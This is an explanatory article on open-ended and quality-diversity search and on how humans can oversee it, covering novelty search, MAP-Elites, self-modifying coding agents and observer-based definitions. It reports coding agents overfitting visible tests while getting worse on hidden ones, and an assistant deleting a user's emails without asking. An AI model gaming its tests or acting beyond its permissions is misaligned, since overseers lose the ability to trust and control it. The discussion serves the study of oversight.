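# Keeping open-ended search within regions humans can understand and endorse

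## Open-ended search and the points where people can steer it

Open-ended search is computation meant to keep producing new and interesting things without a fixed final goal. These things, called artifacts, can be images, game levels, programs, theorems or trained robots. The idea comes from artificial life, a field that studies evolution by simulating it. Natural evolution has kept producing new forms of life for billions of years, but Stanley, Lehman and Soros complained in *Open-endedness* (O'Reilly, 2017) that evolutionary algorithms, which simulate evolution by copying, altering and selecting candidate solutions, typically run for only a couple of days before they settle on one answer or run out of new things to find.

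Most machine learning uses what *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) calls directed search. Someone writes down a formula for what counts as good, the objective function, and an algorithm adjusts the candidate until the formula gives a high value. For example, a designer who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In open-ended search, the designer instead sets up conditions under which many different things can arise, and hopes that some of them will be worth having. Designers accept this uncertainty because people are bad at recognising promising ideas early. For many years AI researchers could not tell whether deep neural networks would succeed, and a search that kept only the obviously promising candidates might well have discarded them.

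### Novelty search

An objective can also mislead the search. If a maze has a dead end right beside the goal, an algorithm that rewards robots for getting close to the goal will breed robots that drive into the dead end and stay there. Lehman and Stanley (2008), in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, called this problem deception and proposed dropping the objective and rewarding only behavior that the search has not produced before. They later argued more generally, in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, that the more ambitious the objective, the less its gradient helps guide the search.

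Their algorithm, novelty search, needs a way to measure how new a behavior is. In the maze, a robot's behavior is simply the spot where it ends up. The algorithm compares that spot with the spots other robots have reached, both in the current population and in an archive, a stored collection of earlier robots that were highly novel when they appeared. It then averages the distance to the k nearest of them:

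ρ(x) = (1/k) · [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here x is the new robot, μ₁ to μₖ are its nearest neighbors, and ρ is the sparseness of the place it has reached. If k is 3 and the distances are 1, 2 and 6, the sparseness is 3. Robots with high sparseness become parents, and any robot whose sparseness exceeds a set threshold enters the archive. The program checks whether a robot has reached the goal only to know when to stop.

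*Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) compares novelty search with ordinary objective-based search, using the same underlying algorithm and settings for both. On a hard maze, novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs, while rewarding closeness to the goal succeeded in 3 and selecting parents at random in 4. When two of the outer walls were removed, so that robots could wander off into empty space, novelty search solved the maze in 5 of 100 runs and objective-based search in 2 of 100, which is not a significant difference. A robot could now always earn a reward by stopping somewhere new in the empty space. Novelty search therefore worked in the closed maze partly because the walls limited the new places a robot could reach.

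### The MAP-Elites loop

Novelty search also does not select for quality. Quality-diversity search adds this criterion by looking for many different artifacts that are each good of their kind. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes in full a widely used quality-diversity algorithm, MAP-Elites.

Suppose a studio wants levels for a platform game. Someone has to choose a measure of quality, say the number of distinct routes from entrance to exit. Someone also has to choose the behavior descriptor, the list of features by which the search decides whether two levels are different. The studio picks size (the number of tiles) and difficulty (the share of attempts that an automated player fails). It cuts each feature into ten bands, which gives a grid of 100 cells. The loop then runs like this:

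1. Generate some random levels, measure them, and put each in its cell. Where two levels fall in the same cell, keep the one with more routes.
2. Pick an occupied cell at random and take its level as the parent.
3. Make a randomly altered copy of the parent.
4. Measure the copy's size, difficulty and number of routes.
5. If the copy's cell is empty, keep the copy there. If another level occupies the cell, the copy takes its place only if it has more routes. Otherwise discard the copy. Go back to step 2.

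Suppose the parent is a small, easy level with three routes, and the alteration adds a pit. The automated player now fails more often, so the copy belongs in a harder cell. It replaces the level already there because it has three routes and that level has only two. The parent keeps its own cell. Levels are compared only within a cell, so a huge, very hard level with two routes never competes with a small one that has ten.

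The levels in the grid form the archive, and every later parent comes from it. At the end the studio has the best level found for each combination of size and difficulty, though some cells may be empty. Mouret and Clune point out that a cell may be empty either because no such level can exist or because the search failed to find one. An empty cell therefore doesn't prove that an artifact is impossible.

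The archive also preserves stepping stones, which are artifacts that matter because something valuable later descends from them, whatever their own worth. A clumsy level with the first moving platform might be one. Mouret and Clune looked for this pattern in a search for small neural networks. Most of the best networks had parents from nearby in the grid, and none of those sampled had a parent more than halfway across it. But when they traced the full ancestry of four randomly chosen networks, the lines often ran through distant regions. Four ancestries are thin evidence, and Mouret and Clune labelled their paper a preliminary draft, though they also report that a study in a different domain found the same thing. If the pattern is general, people who steer a search by deleting dull artifacts cannot know what would have descended from them.

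### Where language models now run the loop

In recent systems the artifacts are often programs, and a language model makes the altered copy in step 3. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) pairs language models with automated evaluators that score each program. In March 2026 the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai, in *AlphaEvolve của Google DeepMind vừa phá 5 kỷ lục về số Ramsey*, reported that the system had raised the known lower bounds of five Ramsey numbers by one each. (A Ramsey number such as R(3,13) is the smallest party that must contain either three mutual acquaintances or thirteen mutual strangers; its lower bound went from 60 to 61.)

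These systems keep an archive of varied programs, as open-ended search does, but they also optimize for a fixed score. That score can rise even when the search has not found a better algorithm. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 121 runs of four such systems. The most common kind of edit was retuning numerical settings, and about 30% of the lines that the runs added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier. On competitive programming problems, the researchers rescored each new best program with hidden tests. Two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30% of the problems examined, improving on the visible tests while getting worse on the hidden ones.

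In *ExpEvolve*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) extract the high-level ideas that explain why some programs score better than others, then use those ideas to direct further edits. They report that this made the search up to five times as sample-efficient on 11 mathematical tasks. Their aim was performance, but a person might also find a list of ideas easier to follow than hundreds of small code changes.

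Other researchers have applied the loop to the agents that write the code. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts with a single coding agent, a program built around a language model that can read, write and run code. In each round, a parent agent analyzes the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The resulting child agent is then tested on a coding benchmark. After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench, a set of software tasks in Python, had risen from 20% to 50%. The language model stayed the same, so the gain came from the tools and working procedures around it. A version without the archive, in which each new agent could build only on the latest one, did worse.

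Successors soon followed. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) describes agents that edit themselves after comparing several agents' attempts at the same task. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) lists other related systems, including one that rewrites its own tools while it works.

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, concede that fully open-ended systems are not yet widely deployed, but argue for acting early because a safety check on today's artifacts may not cover later, stranger ones. Their warning cases are weaker than their argument. In one, an assistant began deleting a user's emails after its memory-compression step dropped an instruction to ask first. This was a real failure of control, but the assistant was carrying out a task, not searching for anything new.

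### Three levels of incentives

The designer of an open-ended search chooses the rewards and the environment, which shape what the search produces through several intermediate steps. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer to someone who regulates an economy or distributes research funds. They distinguish three levels at which the result can drift from what the designer intended.

The *ideal objective* is everything the designer hopes for, including what nobody thought to write down. The studio wants levels that players enjoy and that it would be comfortable selling.

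The *explicit incentives* are what the algorithm actually rewards. In the example, it rewards a level for having more routes than the one currently in the cell. The number of routes was a guess at what makes a level fun, but a level made of forty identical corridors would win its cell and still be boring. Such mistakes are well known in the field. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* observes that experiments of this kind often reveal that researchers asked for something quite different from what they had in mind. Directed search has the same problem, but its reward is usually a fairly direct translation of the goal. In open-ended search, the reward is a hypothesis about which pressures will eventually lead to good results, so there is more room for error.

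The *agent incentives* appear only when the search produces agents that learn. Suppose the studio also evolves its automated players, and every exit is on the right-hand side. The players may acquire a drive to run right, which helps them until someone puts an exit on the left. Ecoffet and colleagues give human hunger as an example from nature. It kept our ancestors alive, but in rich countries obesity and drug addiction now kill more people than starvation does.

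However, they do not regard every such gap as a fault. Evolution "rewarded" survival and reproduction, but humans went on to pursue justice, art and love, often in ways that somewhat reduced their reproduction. On this view, holding agents strictly to the incentives of the search could destroy what is best in them. That is a fair warning against controlling agents too tightly, but it is less comforting to a designer than it sounds, because the people who call evolution's outcome a success are products of that search, whereas a studio or laboratory is in the position of running one.

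The paper's examples are mixed on whether people can steer at such a distance. Breeders made foxes tame in about 30 generations, but the cane toads that people released in Australia to control a pest did great ecological damage and didn't control the pest. One difference is that the fox breeders looked at every generation and chose which foxes to breed next.

### Where people can step in

The level generator offers several places to make such choices.

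**Who selects the parents.** Step 2 picks the parent at random. A designer could instead view a screen of levels and choose which to breed. This is called interactive evolution, and visitors to the website Picbreeder did it with images. People tire too quickly to guide a long search alone, so Ecoffet and colleagues suggest training a model on human preferences to help guide it. Zhang and colleagues used a formula in which an agent's chance of becoming a parent rises with its score and falls with the number of working children it already has, but never reaches zero.

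**Which differences count.** The search spreads levels out only by size and difficulty, so all 100 could share one gloomy dungeon theme. The studio could add more features to the descriptor, but if it adds violence in order to monitor it, MAP-Elites will search for the best level at every degree of violence, including the highest.

People can steer a search by forbidding some results. The studio, for example, can refuse any level that no player can finish. A minimal criterion is a pass-or-fail condition for reproducing, with no reward for exceeding it. The Darwin Gödel Machine has one: a new agent enters the archive only if it runs and can still edit code. This keeps evolution going but doesn't test whether anyone would approve of the agent. Ecoffet and colleagues also propose a much harder test, in which the search must fill the desirable cells without ever discovering a high-scoring artifact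 in the forbidden ones. That would be excessive for game levels, since trying out a bad level harms nobody, but it makes more sense for a robot that could wreck itself during the trial.

Before step 5, the studio could add a **value filter**, a written or learned test that admits to the archive only levels judged acceptable or worthwhile. Because every parent comes from the archive, rejecting a level also rules out everything that would have descended from it, including any stepping stones.

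All of this assumes that people keep control of the loop. Zhang and colleagues kept it by letting their agents rewrite themselves but not the rules for choosing parents or maintaining the archive, although the researchers name lifting that limit as future work. In *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, Yu, Gong and colleagues (2026) go further by having one agent rewrite both its own instructions and those of a second agent, which designs optimization algorithms. Their system still picks parents by a human-written rule, borrowed from Zhang's group.

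**Who counts as the observer.** Artifacts are novel and learnable relative to an observer, which can be a person, a group or an AI system. Learnable means that seeing earlier artifacts makes later ones easier to predict. The choice of observer affects all the other choices. For example, an experienced player of platform games may find a level stale that surprises a ten-year-old, and may enjoy levels in which the child sees no pattern.

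## Choosing the observer: people or AI systems

The ten-year-old and the experienced player judge the same levels differently because they expect different things. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) accounts for such differences by defining open-endedness relative to an observer. A system is open-ended for an observer only if that observer finds its artifacts both novel and learnable. Anyone steering a search therefore has to choose an observer before asking whether the search is making progress.

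### Novelty and learnability in symbols

The system produces artifacts one after another. The observer studies the first t artifacts and builds a statistical model of later ones. The loss ℓ(t, T) measures how badly that model predicts artifact T. E[…] is the average over chance, roughly what an observer would get by running many identical copies of the system and averaging the results.

*Novelty:* for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

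*Learnability:* for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

The novelty condition holds the observer's model fixed at time t. For every later artifact, a less predictable one must eventually follow, though not necessarily immediately. The learnability condition holds the artifact fixed and varies the history. The more earlier artifacts the observer has seen, the better it must predict this one.

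Suppose a player looks through four game levels in order and tries to guess the layout of the ones still to come. The losses might be these:

| Levels seen so far | Loss on level 2 | Loss on level 3 | Loss on level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 and 2 | – | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | – | – | 2 |

The losses rise along each row because a player who stops learning finds later levels harder and harder to predict, which is what novelty means here. Learnability appears in the columns, where losses fall as the player sees more levels. For example, the loss on level 4 is 4 points for a player who has seen one level but only 2 for a player who has seen three. The table can only show finitely many levels, but novelty also requires something less predictable than level 4 to turn up later, then something less predictable than that, and so on without end.

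Suppose the player's memory is now full. While studying level 3, the player forgets a trick from level 1 that level 4 relies on, and ℓ(3,4) rises from 2 to 3.5. The last column becomes 4, 3, 3.5. Seeing another level has made the prediction worse, so learnability fails, although the levels haven't changed. Hughes and colleagues give the example of someone reading ever harder Wikipedia articles. A reader who has forgotten what a derivative is will struggle with the article on the chain rule, however many articles they have already read.

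Taken literally, the learnability condition fails if a single irrelevant level leaves the loss unchanged. The paper describes the condition as strict and offers a weaker one, in which the probability that a longer history fails to reduce the loss stays below some small number δ. Tests with real people would need something like the weaker version, since people get tired and have bad days.

### What the conditions exclude

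Both conditions help to keep out noise. Random static on a television is a familiar problem in building curious agents, because an agent that seeks out surprise may never stop watching it. An observer soon learns that every pixel is equally likely to take any value. After that, the observer still cannot predict individual frames, but later frames are no harder to predict than earlier ones, so the average loss stops rising and the static does not meet the novelty condition.

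Suppose someone keeps switching a television to random channels, each with its own unrelated pattern. Every switch can surprise the observer, so the sequence is novel. But the earlier channels carry no information about the next one, so a longer history doesn't help the observer predict it, and the sequence isn't learnable.

Whether a system is open-ended depends on who observes it. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse might find the designs new but could never grasp the principles behind them. A superintelligent alien with vast knowledge of aerospace could analyze every design but might find none of them new. A student of aerospace engineering would find the designs both new and learnable, so of the three, only the student would call the system open-ended.

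Many earlier accounts treated interestingness as essential, but this definition replaces it with the choice of loss function. A research student who follows another laboratory's papers will probably ignore the font and study the methods, so a wrong guess about the font adds nothing to the student's loss. In the studio's case, a loss that counts wall colors could make a generator look open-ended when it merely repaints old levels in ever stranger colors, although a player trying to predict routes would see the same level every time. Choosing an observer therefore includes choosing what that observer tries to predict. The mathematics doesn't determine this choice, so whoever runs the search must make it. The paper does require the observer to fix the loss in advance, without knowledge of the system. Otherwise an observer could throw away the system's artifacts, invent better ones and call the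 system open-ended because of them.

Observers also stop watching at some point. A system is finitely open-ended if it meets the conditions up to a time horizon τ. The paper's example is AdA, an agent that learned to solve tasks in a simulated 3D world while an automatic curriculum kept choosing tasks it could learn from. A person trying to predict what AdA would manage next kept seeing new abilities, but the novelty began to level off after about a month of training, so AdA's horizon is roughly one month. The world's 25 billion task variants were not rich enough to sustain the novelty for longer, and the agent's neural network was too small.

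### People, AI systems and proxy observers

Hughes and colleagues allow any observer in their definition, but they call humans the pre-eminent class of observers. Their reason is partly practical, since people want artifacts that are valuable to people, and this requirement rules out most of the space a search could explore.

The other part is safety. People can't give informed direction to a system unless they at least partly understand the significance of what it produces. An AI observer with more memory than a person could keep learning from artifacts long after people had stopped understanding them, much as a reader with perfect recall could keep learning from Wikipedia after others had forgotten the basics. The observer might then correctly judge that the search was open-ended for itself, but that wouldn't show that people still understood the artifacts.

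Human observers also differ in how long they can keep learning from a system. According to Hughes and colleagues, an expert Go player can still learn from a self-taught program at a stage where an average player no longer can. When the observer is humanity as a whole, human technology stays open-ended only because people compress knowledge into forms that their collective memory can hold. If a laboratory appoints its best specialist as the observer, that person will probably be able to keep learning from the system for longer than a panel of ordinary users could, but fewer people will be able to check what the specialist reports.

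Since human attention is scarce, designers often put a substitute inside the loop. The paper calls this a *proxy observer*: an observer whose feedback changes the system, guiding it toward artifacts that the real, external observer should find novel and learnable. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, had a simple one. It played against itself, so it observed its own strategy as an opponent and improved in response. Earlier proxies in reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards, relied on simple quantities such as the agent's prediction error. Designers can now use foundation models, which are large models trained on broad collections of text or images, on the theory that these have absorbed much of what people find interesting. (Some designers use them as filters on the archive.)

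A proxy can't establish whether the search is open-ended for people, because the definition requires an observer who does not intervene in the system, and a proxy intervenes by design. If a search optimizes for the proxy's measure of novelty, people still have to check from outside the system whether they find the results novel.

### A vision model in the observer's place

Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*, tried out such a substitute. Their method, ASAL, searches for interesting simulations of artificial life, and its observer is CLIP, a model trained on images and captions from the internet. CLIP turns each image into a list of numbers, and similar images get similar lists. To score a simulation, ASAL takes pictures of it as it runs and compares each picture with the earlier one it most resembles:

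score = average over T of [ the highest similarity between picture T and any earlier picture T′ ]

A low score is good here because it means the simulation keeps producing pictures unlike any it has shown before. This is close to novelty search with a single nearest neighbor, applied to the history of one simulation.

The researchers applied the score to a family of cellular automata, grids of cells that switch on or off depending on how many of their eight neighbors are on. The family has 2¹⁸ = 262,144 sets of rules, few enough for ASAL to try them all. Conway's Game of Life, the most famous member, ranked in the top 5%. The best-scoring rules produced patterns that neither froze nor became chaotic.

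The Game of Life's ranking is encouraging, but the top 5% of the family is about 13,000 sets of rules, so thousands of others may have scored higher. The main text reports no test of whether people find those rules more open-ended. Kumar and colleagues also compared CLIP with a second vision model, DINOv2, and with raw pixels in a search for a varied collection of simulations. In their qualitative judgment, CLIP seemed slightly better than DINOv2 at producing variety as people see it, and both were clearly better than pixels. A rule chosen with CLIP also followed a more divergent path than the Game of Life, but the researchers plotted the paths in CLIP's own space, where a rule selected for divergence would tend to do well.

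ASAL's score also covers only half of the definition. CLIP doesn't learn from the pictures as they arrive, so the score doesn't measure whether a longer history makes later pictures easier to predict. A simulation that jumped between unrelated scenes, like the television that keeps changing channels, could score very well. The researchers avoided one version of this problem by leaving out neural cellular automata, whose update rules are neural networks, because they suspected such flexible systems might produce novelty without meaningful structure. They also left out Lenia and Boids, two other families of simulations, because early experiments suggested that novelty was hard to sustain in them.

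A follow-up, *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025), gives the AI more control. A second model, Gemma-3, generates a new target, ASAL searches for a simulation that matches it, and the cycle repeats. Gemma-3 is a proxy observer that also directs the search. This may be a good way to keep a search moving, but people then have to understand the targets as well as the simulations.

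*TerraLingua* (2026) takes the opposite approach and uses an AI observer that feeds nothing back into the world it studies. Agents that run on language models live in a grid world with scarce food and limited lifespans. They leave written artifacts that others can read and modify after the agents that made them die. A separate "AI Anthropologist" reads the logs and describes the behavior, groups and artifacts that emerge. The paper's reason for this separation is that judges inside the loop alter what they are supposed to study. This kind of observer can't steer the search, but it could help people keep up with one that produces more than they can read. People would still need to check its reports against some of the raw logs, since a fluent summary may leave out an important artifact.

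### Prediction without understanding

Hughes and colleagues argue that when people can no longer understand a system's artifacts, the system is no longer open-ended for them, because it is no longer learnable. If so, the conditions for open-endedness and for safe oversight overlap. But their definition of learnability is based on prediction, and people can often predict things they don't understand.

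An overseer of the Darwin Gödel Machine's self-modifying coding agents might learn from past agents that the next one will probably be longer and score a little higher on the benchmark. With a loss based on length and score, each additional agent could improve the overseer's forecast, even if the overseer could not understand a single function in the code. One remedy is a more demanding loss that requires the overseer to predict what an agent will do on a task it has never attempted, or which of its tools will fail. This is closer to understanding, but someone has to design the test, and the definition doesn't specify how demanding it should be.

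The definition also allows each new artifact to be harder to predict than the last, even for an observer who has seen all the earlier ones, because neither of its conditions limits the loss on the next artifact. Suppose that the loss is ℓ(t, T) = T² − t. Later artifacts are always less predictable, and each additional artifact seen lowers the loss on any future one by 1, so the system is both novel and learnable. But an observer who has seen everything so far faces a loss of 3 on artifact 2, 7 on artifact 3 and 13 on artifact 4. In the table of game levels, by contrast, the loss on the next level was always 2. A designer who wants people to keep up should track the loss on the next artifact, ℓ(t, t+1), and slow the search down if it keeps growing.

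### Learnable, but worthless or harmful

Even a person who understands every artifact may not want any of them. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that in a field as broad as mathematics or protein design, an open-ended system might end up producing obscure theorems or useless proteins. They consider how to direct such a system toward a goal while keeping it open-ended an unsolved problem. A search can also produce a long series of instructive artifacts and still leave parts of its space unexplored. For example, other researchers found strategies that beat reimplementations of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, and were simple enough for amateurs to learn.

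Harmful artifacts can satisfy the definition as well. A series of increasingly potent toxins, each building on the chemistry of the last, could be novel and highly learnable to a chemist. Sheth and colleagues, who adopt the Hughes definition, use the similar example of a system whose scientific discoveries eventually include one that enables dangerous biological agents. They therefore add a separate quantity, the alignment loss, which is lower the better an artifact fits human values. They say outright that alignment is "not derivable from novelty and learnability alone". An artifact A counts as aligned at time t if

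E[L_align(Mₜ, A)] ≤ ε,

where Mₜ is the observer's model at time t and ε is the highest loss that people are willing to accept. The certification fails if one artifact passes and a later one exceeds the threshold.

This puts the missing element in the right place, but it leaves open who assigns the alignment loss and how. The formula also uses Mₜ, the observer's model at the time of certification, to evaluate both the earlier and the later artifact. If the observer at time t doesn't suspect that a later discovery could be dangerous, the estimated loss may stay low and the discovery will pass. The formula thus covers dangers the observer can already foresee, whereas the worry about open-ended search is largely about dangers nobody foresees. The studio would do better to judge each new level again when it appears, using whatever the judges have learned by then.

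A designer should therefore ask people at least whether they can follow each batch of artifacts and whether they want it. A yes to one question doesn't imply a yes to the other. Players may learn easily from a level that turns out to be cruel, and people may welcome a drug whose mechanism nobody can explain.

### A simpler definition, and doubts about measuring

*A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2023) also makes open-endedness depend on an observer. An observer considers a process open-ended if, at any time, it will still produce something the observer regards as new. The process must therefore produce infinitely many distinct things, but they don't have to become harder to predict, and the observer doesn't have to learn anything.

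Sigaud and colleagues give two examples of trivial processes that a naive observer would have to call open-ended. One agent sets itself the goal of counting to 1, then 2, then 3, and another tries to travel ever closer to its top speed. Neither runs out of new goals. The Hughes definition handles counting more neatly, because an observer who has grasped the pattern can predict every later number, so nothing is novel. Sigaud and colleagues suggest instead that observers could demand substantial or interesting novelty, or that the process should keep generating new *kinds* of goals as well as new goals. They admit that the new kinds could be trivial too.

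*Towards origins of virtual artificial life* describes a scheme by Banzhaf and colleagues that separates trivial from substantial novelty by how much of the observer's model it changes. Another arrangement of pits is a variation, because the model already covers it. The first moving platform would be an innovation, because it adds a type of object to the model. A level that lets players rewrite the rules of the game might count as a transformation, which changes the model's underlying concepts. Under this scheme, a system is open-ended only if it keeps producing innovations and transformations. This is a demanding requirement, because each innovation opens up a space that the search then fills with variations.

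An infinite process also can't be tested directly. Sigaud and colleagues propose counting the new goals that an agent discovers over its lifetime and extrapolating the curve. The agent is open-ended if the total keeps growing, even slowly, rather than approaching a constant. But the extrapolation could go wrong. Someone who had stopped watching AdA after two weeks might well have wrongly predicted that the novelty would continue.

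Kumar and colleagues cite Susan Stepney and Simon Hickinbotham for the view that open-endedness, by definition, cannot be quantified, and Hughes and colleagues explicitly disagree with them. *Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution* (Channon, Bedau and colleagues, 2024) summarizes their position in more moderate terms. Stepney and Hickinbotham studied Stringmol, a simulated chemistry in which an arms race with parasites led to a range of innovations. They began with general measures of evolutionary activity, then had to devise specific ones to analyze some of what had evolved. They argue that any study of open-endedness will need both steps. General measures can indicate that something is happening, but researchers must look at the system before they know what else to measure.

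Hughes and colleagues reply that once the observer is fixed, the claim becomes objective and experiments can test it. They also suggest that all reasonable observers might eventually agree, if their predictions came to resemble Solomonoff induction, an idealized method that considers every computable explanation and favors the simple ones. That possible agreement is little help to a designer whose observers are people with limited memories.

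Fixing the observer makes the question measurable but brings back the problem that Stepney and Hickinbotham describe. The loss must be chosen before anyone has seen the system, and an open-ended system may produce things the loss was not designed to capture. If the studio's loss covers only the layout of single-player levels, it may not capture what is new about the first two-player level. If the studio revises the loss, it can register the invention but can no longer compare the new figures with the old ones. It could keep the original loss for comparison and add new measures as needed, recording when and why it added each. People would still have to notice that something deserved a new measure, and their standards may change over time.

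## Choosing which differences count as variety

An observer's loss function specifies what people try to predict, but the behavior descriptor largely determines which artifacts a quality-diversity search keeps. In the studio's generator, the descriptor consists of size and difficulty. Suppose the search produces two levels of equal size and difficulty, one a tower of ladders and the other a chase across collapsing bridges. MAP-Elites assigns both to the same cell, keeps the one with more routes and discards the other, although nobody at the studio prefers ladders to bridges. If a third level copies the tower and adds 200 tiles of empty sky, it may go in a different cell and be kept.

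The search therefore pursues any difference the descriptor includes, even one no player would care about, and finds other differences only by luck. Grillotti and Cully (2021), in *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation*, give the example of a robot arm that pushes an air-hockey puck. If the descriptor is the puck's final position, the search looks for shots that end in many different places. It gains nothing from a second way of reaching the same place, such as a shot that bounces off the wall.

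### The price of another axis

The studio could add features to the descriptor, but each new feature split into ten bands multiplies the number of cells by ten. Two features give 100 cells, three give 1,000 and six give a million. A search that tests 100,000 levels could fill at most a tenth of the million cells.

More cells also mean less competition. If 100,000 levels are spread over 100 cells, each cell gets 1,000 candidates on average, so the one it keeps is probably better than many others. With a million cells, most levels in the archive had no competition for their cell. The studio would get a huge collection of mediocre levels that nobody would have time to look through.

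A variant called CVT-MAP-Elites avoids this problem by fixing the number of cells in advance. It spreads that many points over the descriptor space and assigns each artifact to the nearest one. When the studio adds a feature, the number of cells stays the same, but each cell covers a wider range of levels. Another problem, which Grillotti and Cully point out, is that the artifacts that can exist may occupy only a small part of the space, so most cells stay empty whatever the search does.

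*Complex System Exploration with Interactive Human Guidance* (Morel, Moulin-Frier and Barla, 2025) describes a search that uses ten features to compare patterns. The search picks a random target in the feature space, finds the stored pattern closest to it and alters that pattern. Each comparison uses only three of the ten features, drawn at random, which prevents a few features from dominating every choice. This produced more variety than comparing patterns on all ten.

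### Axes that people write down

A hand-designed descriptor has the advantage that people can read it. If the archive has no small, hard levels, the studio can see that they are missing. But a readable feature may not capture the kind of variety its designer had in mind.

In *Hierarchically Organized Latent Modules for Exploratory Search in Morphogenetic Systems*, Etcheverry, Moulin-Frier and Oudeyer (2020) tested this in Lenia, a continuous relative of the Game of Life that produces both creature-like blobs and spreading textures. They built five descriptors, each of which summarized a pattern in eight numbers. Three used standard measurements, such as the shape of a pattern's outline, and two came from neural networks trained on earlier Lenia patterns. Each search generated 5,000 patterns, the first 1,000 at random.

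Every search found a lot of variety by its own descriptor and little by the other four. The clearest failure came from a descriptor based on spatial frequencies, which the researchers had designed to capture texture in general. The search filled its archive with narrow and wide vertical stripes, which counted as diverse by that descriptor because they differed in frequency.

The search's coverage figure cannot reveal this failure because it counts the same differences used to guide the search. The researchers found it by measuring each collection with descriptors that its search had not used, and by looking at the patterns. The studio could likewise count the themes or enemy types in a finished archive. If hundreds of occupied cells all share one theme, the descriptor misses a difference that players would notice.

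### Axes compressed from data

Someone who can't name the important differences in advance can let an algorithm extract them from raw data. AURORA, which Grillotti and Cully describe, does this with an encoder that compresses a robot's sensor readings into a short list of numbers. The encoder is usually half of an autoencoder, a neural network that is also trained to rebuild the original data from those numbers. In one task, the encoder reduces a camera picture of a six-legged robot from 12,288 numbers to ten by default, and those ten become the descriptor.

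The search and the encoder then develop together:

1. The search copies and alters robots from the archive, runs them and records their sensor data.
2. The encoder turns the data into descriptors. A new robot can enter the archive if it is far enough from its nearest neighbor there, or if it performs well enough to replace a similar one.
3. After iteration 10, the algorithm retrains the encoder on the data of every robot in the archive. It does so again after iterations 30, 60, 100 and 150, with ever longer gaps, because the archive changes less as the search goes on.
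4. The retrained encoder gives every robot a new descriptor, so the algorithm recomputes them all.
5. At regular intervals, the algorithm empties the archive and adds the robots back one at a time. Robots that now lie too close to others may not get back in.

The meaning of "far enough" has to change too, since retraining can stretch or shrink the whole descriptor space. AURORA adjusts the minimum distance d at every iteration:

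d ← d × [1 + K · (n − N)]

Here n is the number of robots in the archive, N is the number the user wants, and K sets the strength of the correction. If the archive has 1,000 robots too many and K is 0.00001, d grows by 1% and entry becomes slightly harder.

Grillotti and Cully compared AURORA with a search that used hand-coded final positions, running each method 20 times on three simulated tasks. AURORA covered nearly as many final positions as the hand-coded search, although nobody had programmed it to seek variety in position. *Neuroevolution is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery* (2022) likewise reports only a very small loss of performance when AURORA's descriptors replaced predefined ones.

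AURORA also found variety that the hand-coded descriptor had missed. Its air-hockey shots took more varied paths to the same places, although the best shot for each final position tended to use more energy. Some of its six-legged robots learned to roll onto their backs, which counted as new because it changed the camera picture. A person might want this behavior as a way to recover from a fall or might consider it useless, and the encoder has no information about which. If the studio trained an encoder on screenshots, its few numbers might well encode the color of the sky, because the sky fills so many pixels.

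The learned space can also place similar behaviors far apart. In the maze task, a version of AURORA with only two descriptor numbers did this to some robots that had stopped in almost the same spot. Training a fresh encoder on the same final archive produced a more coherent map, so the problem probably came from updating the old encoder piecemeal while the search explored unevenly. Updating the encoder too rarely, however, reduced coverage. An engineer can look for both problems by plotting coverage over time and checking whether neighbors in the archive resemble each other.

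### Axes learned from comparisons

People can often recognize a difference they cannot define. *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method, QDHF, that uses this ability to learn a descriptor. A judge looks at three artifacts and decides whether the second or the third is more like the first. For example, a player might say that a tower of ladders is more like a climbing wall than like a bridge chase.

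The method first describes each artifact with a list of features, which can come from a neural network. It then multiplies the features by learned weights and adds them up to get a much shorter list, usually two numbers. This step is the latent projection, and each of the two numbers becomes an axis of the archive. Training adjusts the weights so that distances on the resulting map agree with the judge. If the judge found artifact 2 more like artifact 1 than artifact 3 was, the loss for that comparison is

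L = max(0, m + D(z₁, z₂) − D(z₁, z₃)),

where z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the artifacts' positions on the map, D is the distance between two positions and m is a safety margin. Suppose m is 1, the climbing wall lies 3 units from the tower, and the bridge chase lies 2.5 units away. The loss is 1 + 3 − 2.5 = 1.5. If training moves the wall to 1.5 units and the chase to 3, the formula gives −0.5, which the maximum turns into 0. The comparison then needs no further correction.

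Judgments about the random artifacts at the start of a search may not fit the better ones found later. QDHF therefore collects judgments in four rounds, at the first iteration and after 10%, 25% and 50% of the run. After each round, it retrains the projection and sorts the current artifacts into a new archive.

Ding and colleagues tested this on a robot arm with ten joints and on a robot in a maze. They wanted variety in where the arm's tip or the robot ended up, and a program with access to the true positions answered the similarity questions. QDHF received 1,000 answers for the arm and 200 for the maze. The table gives the share of position cells each method reached at any time during the search, and the share still represented in its final archive.

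| Descriptor | Arm, whole search | Arm, final archive | Maze, whole search | Maze, final archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed (true position) | 79.5% | 79.5% | 52.7% | 52.6% |
| QDHF | 77.3% | 59.9% | 51.3% | 27.2% |
| QDHF with all questions asked at the start | 62.7% | 34.1% | 37.9% | 24.4% |
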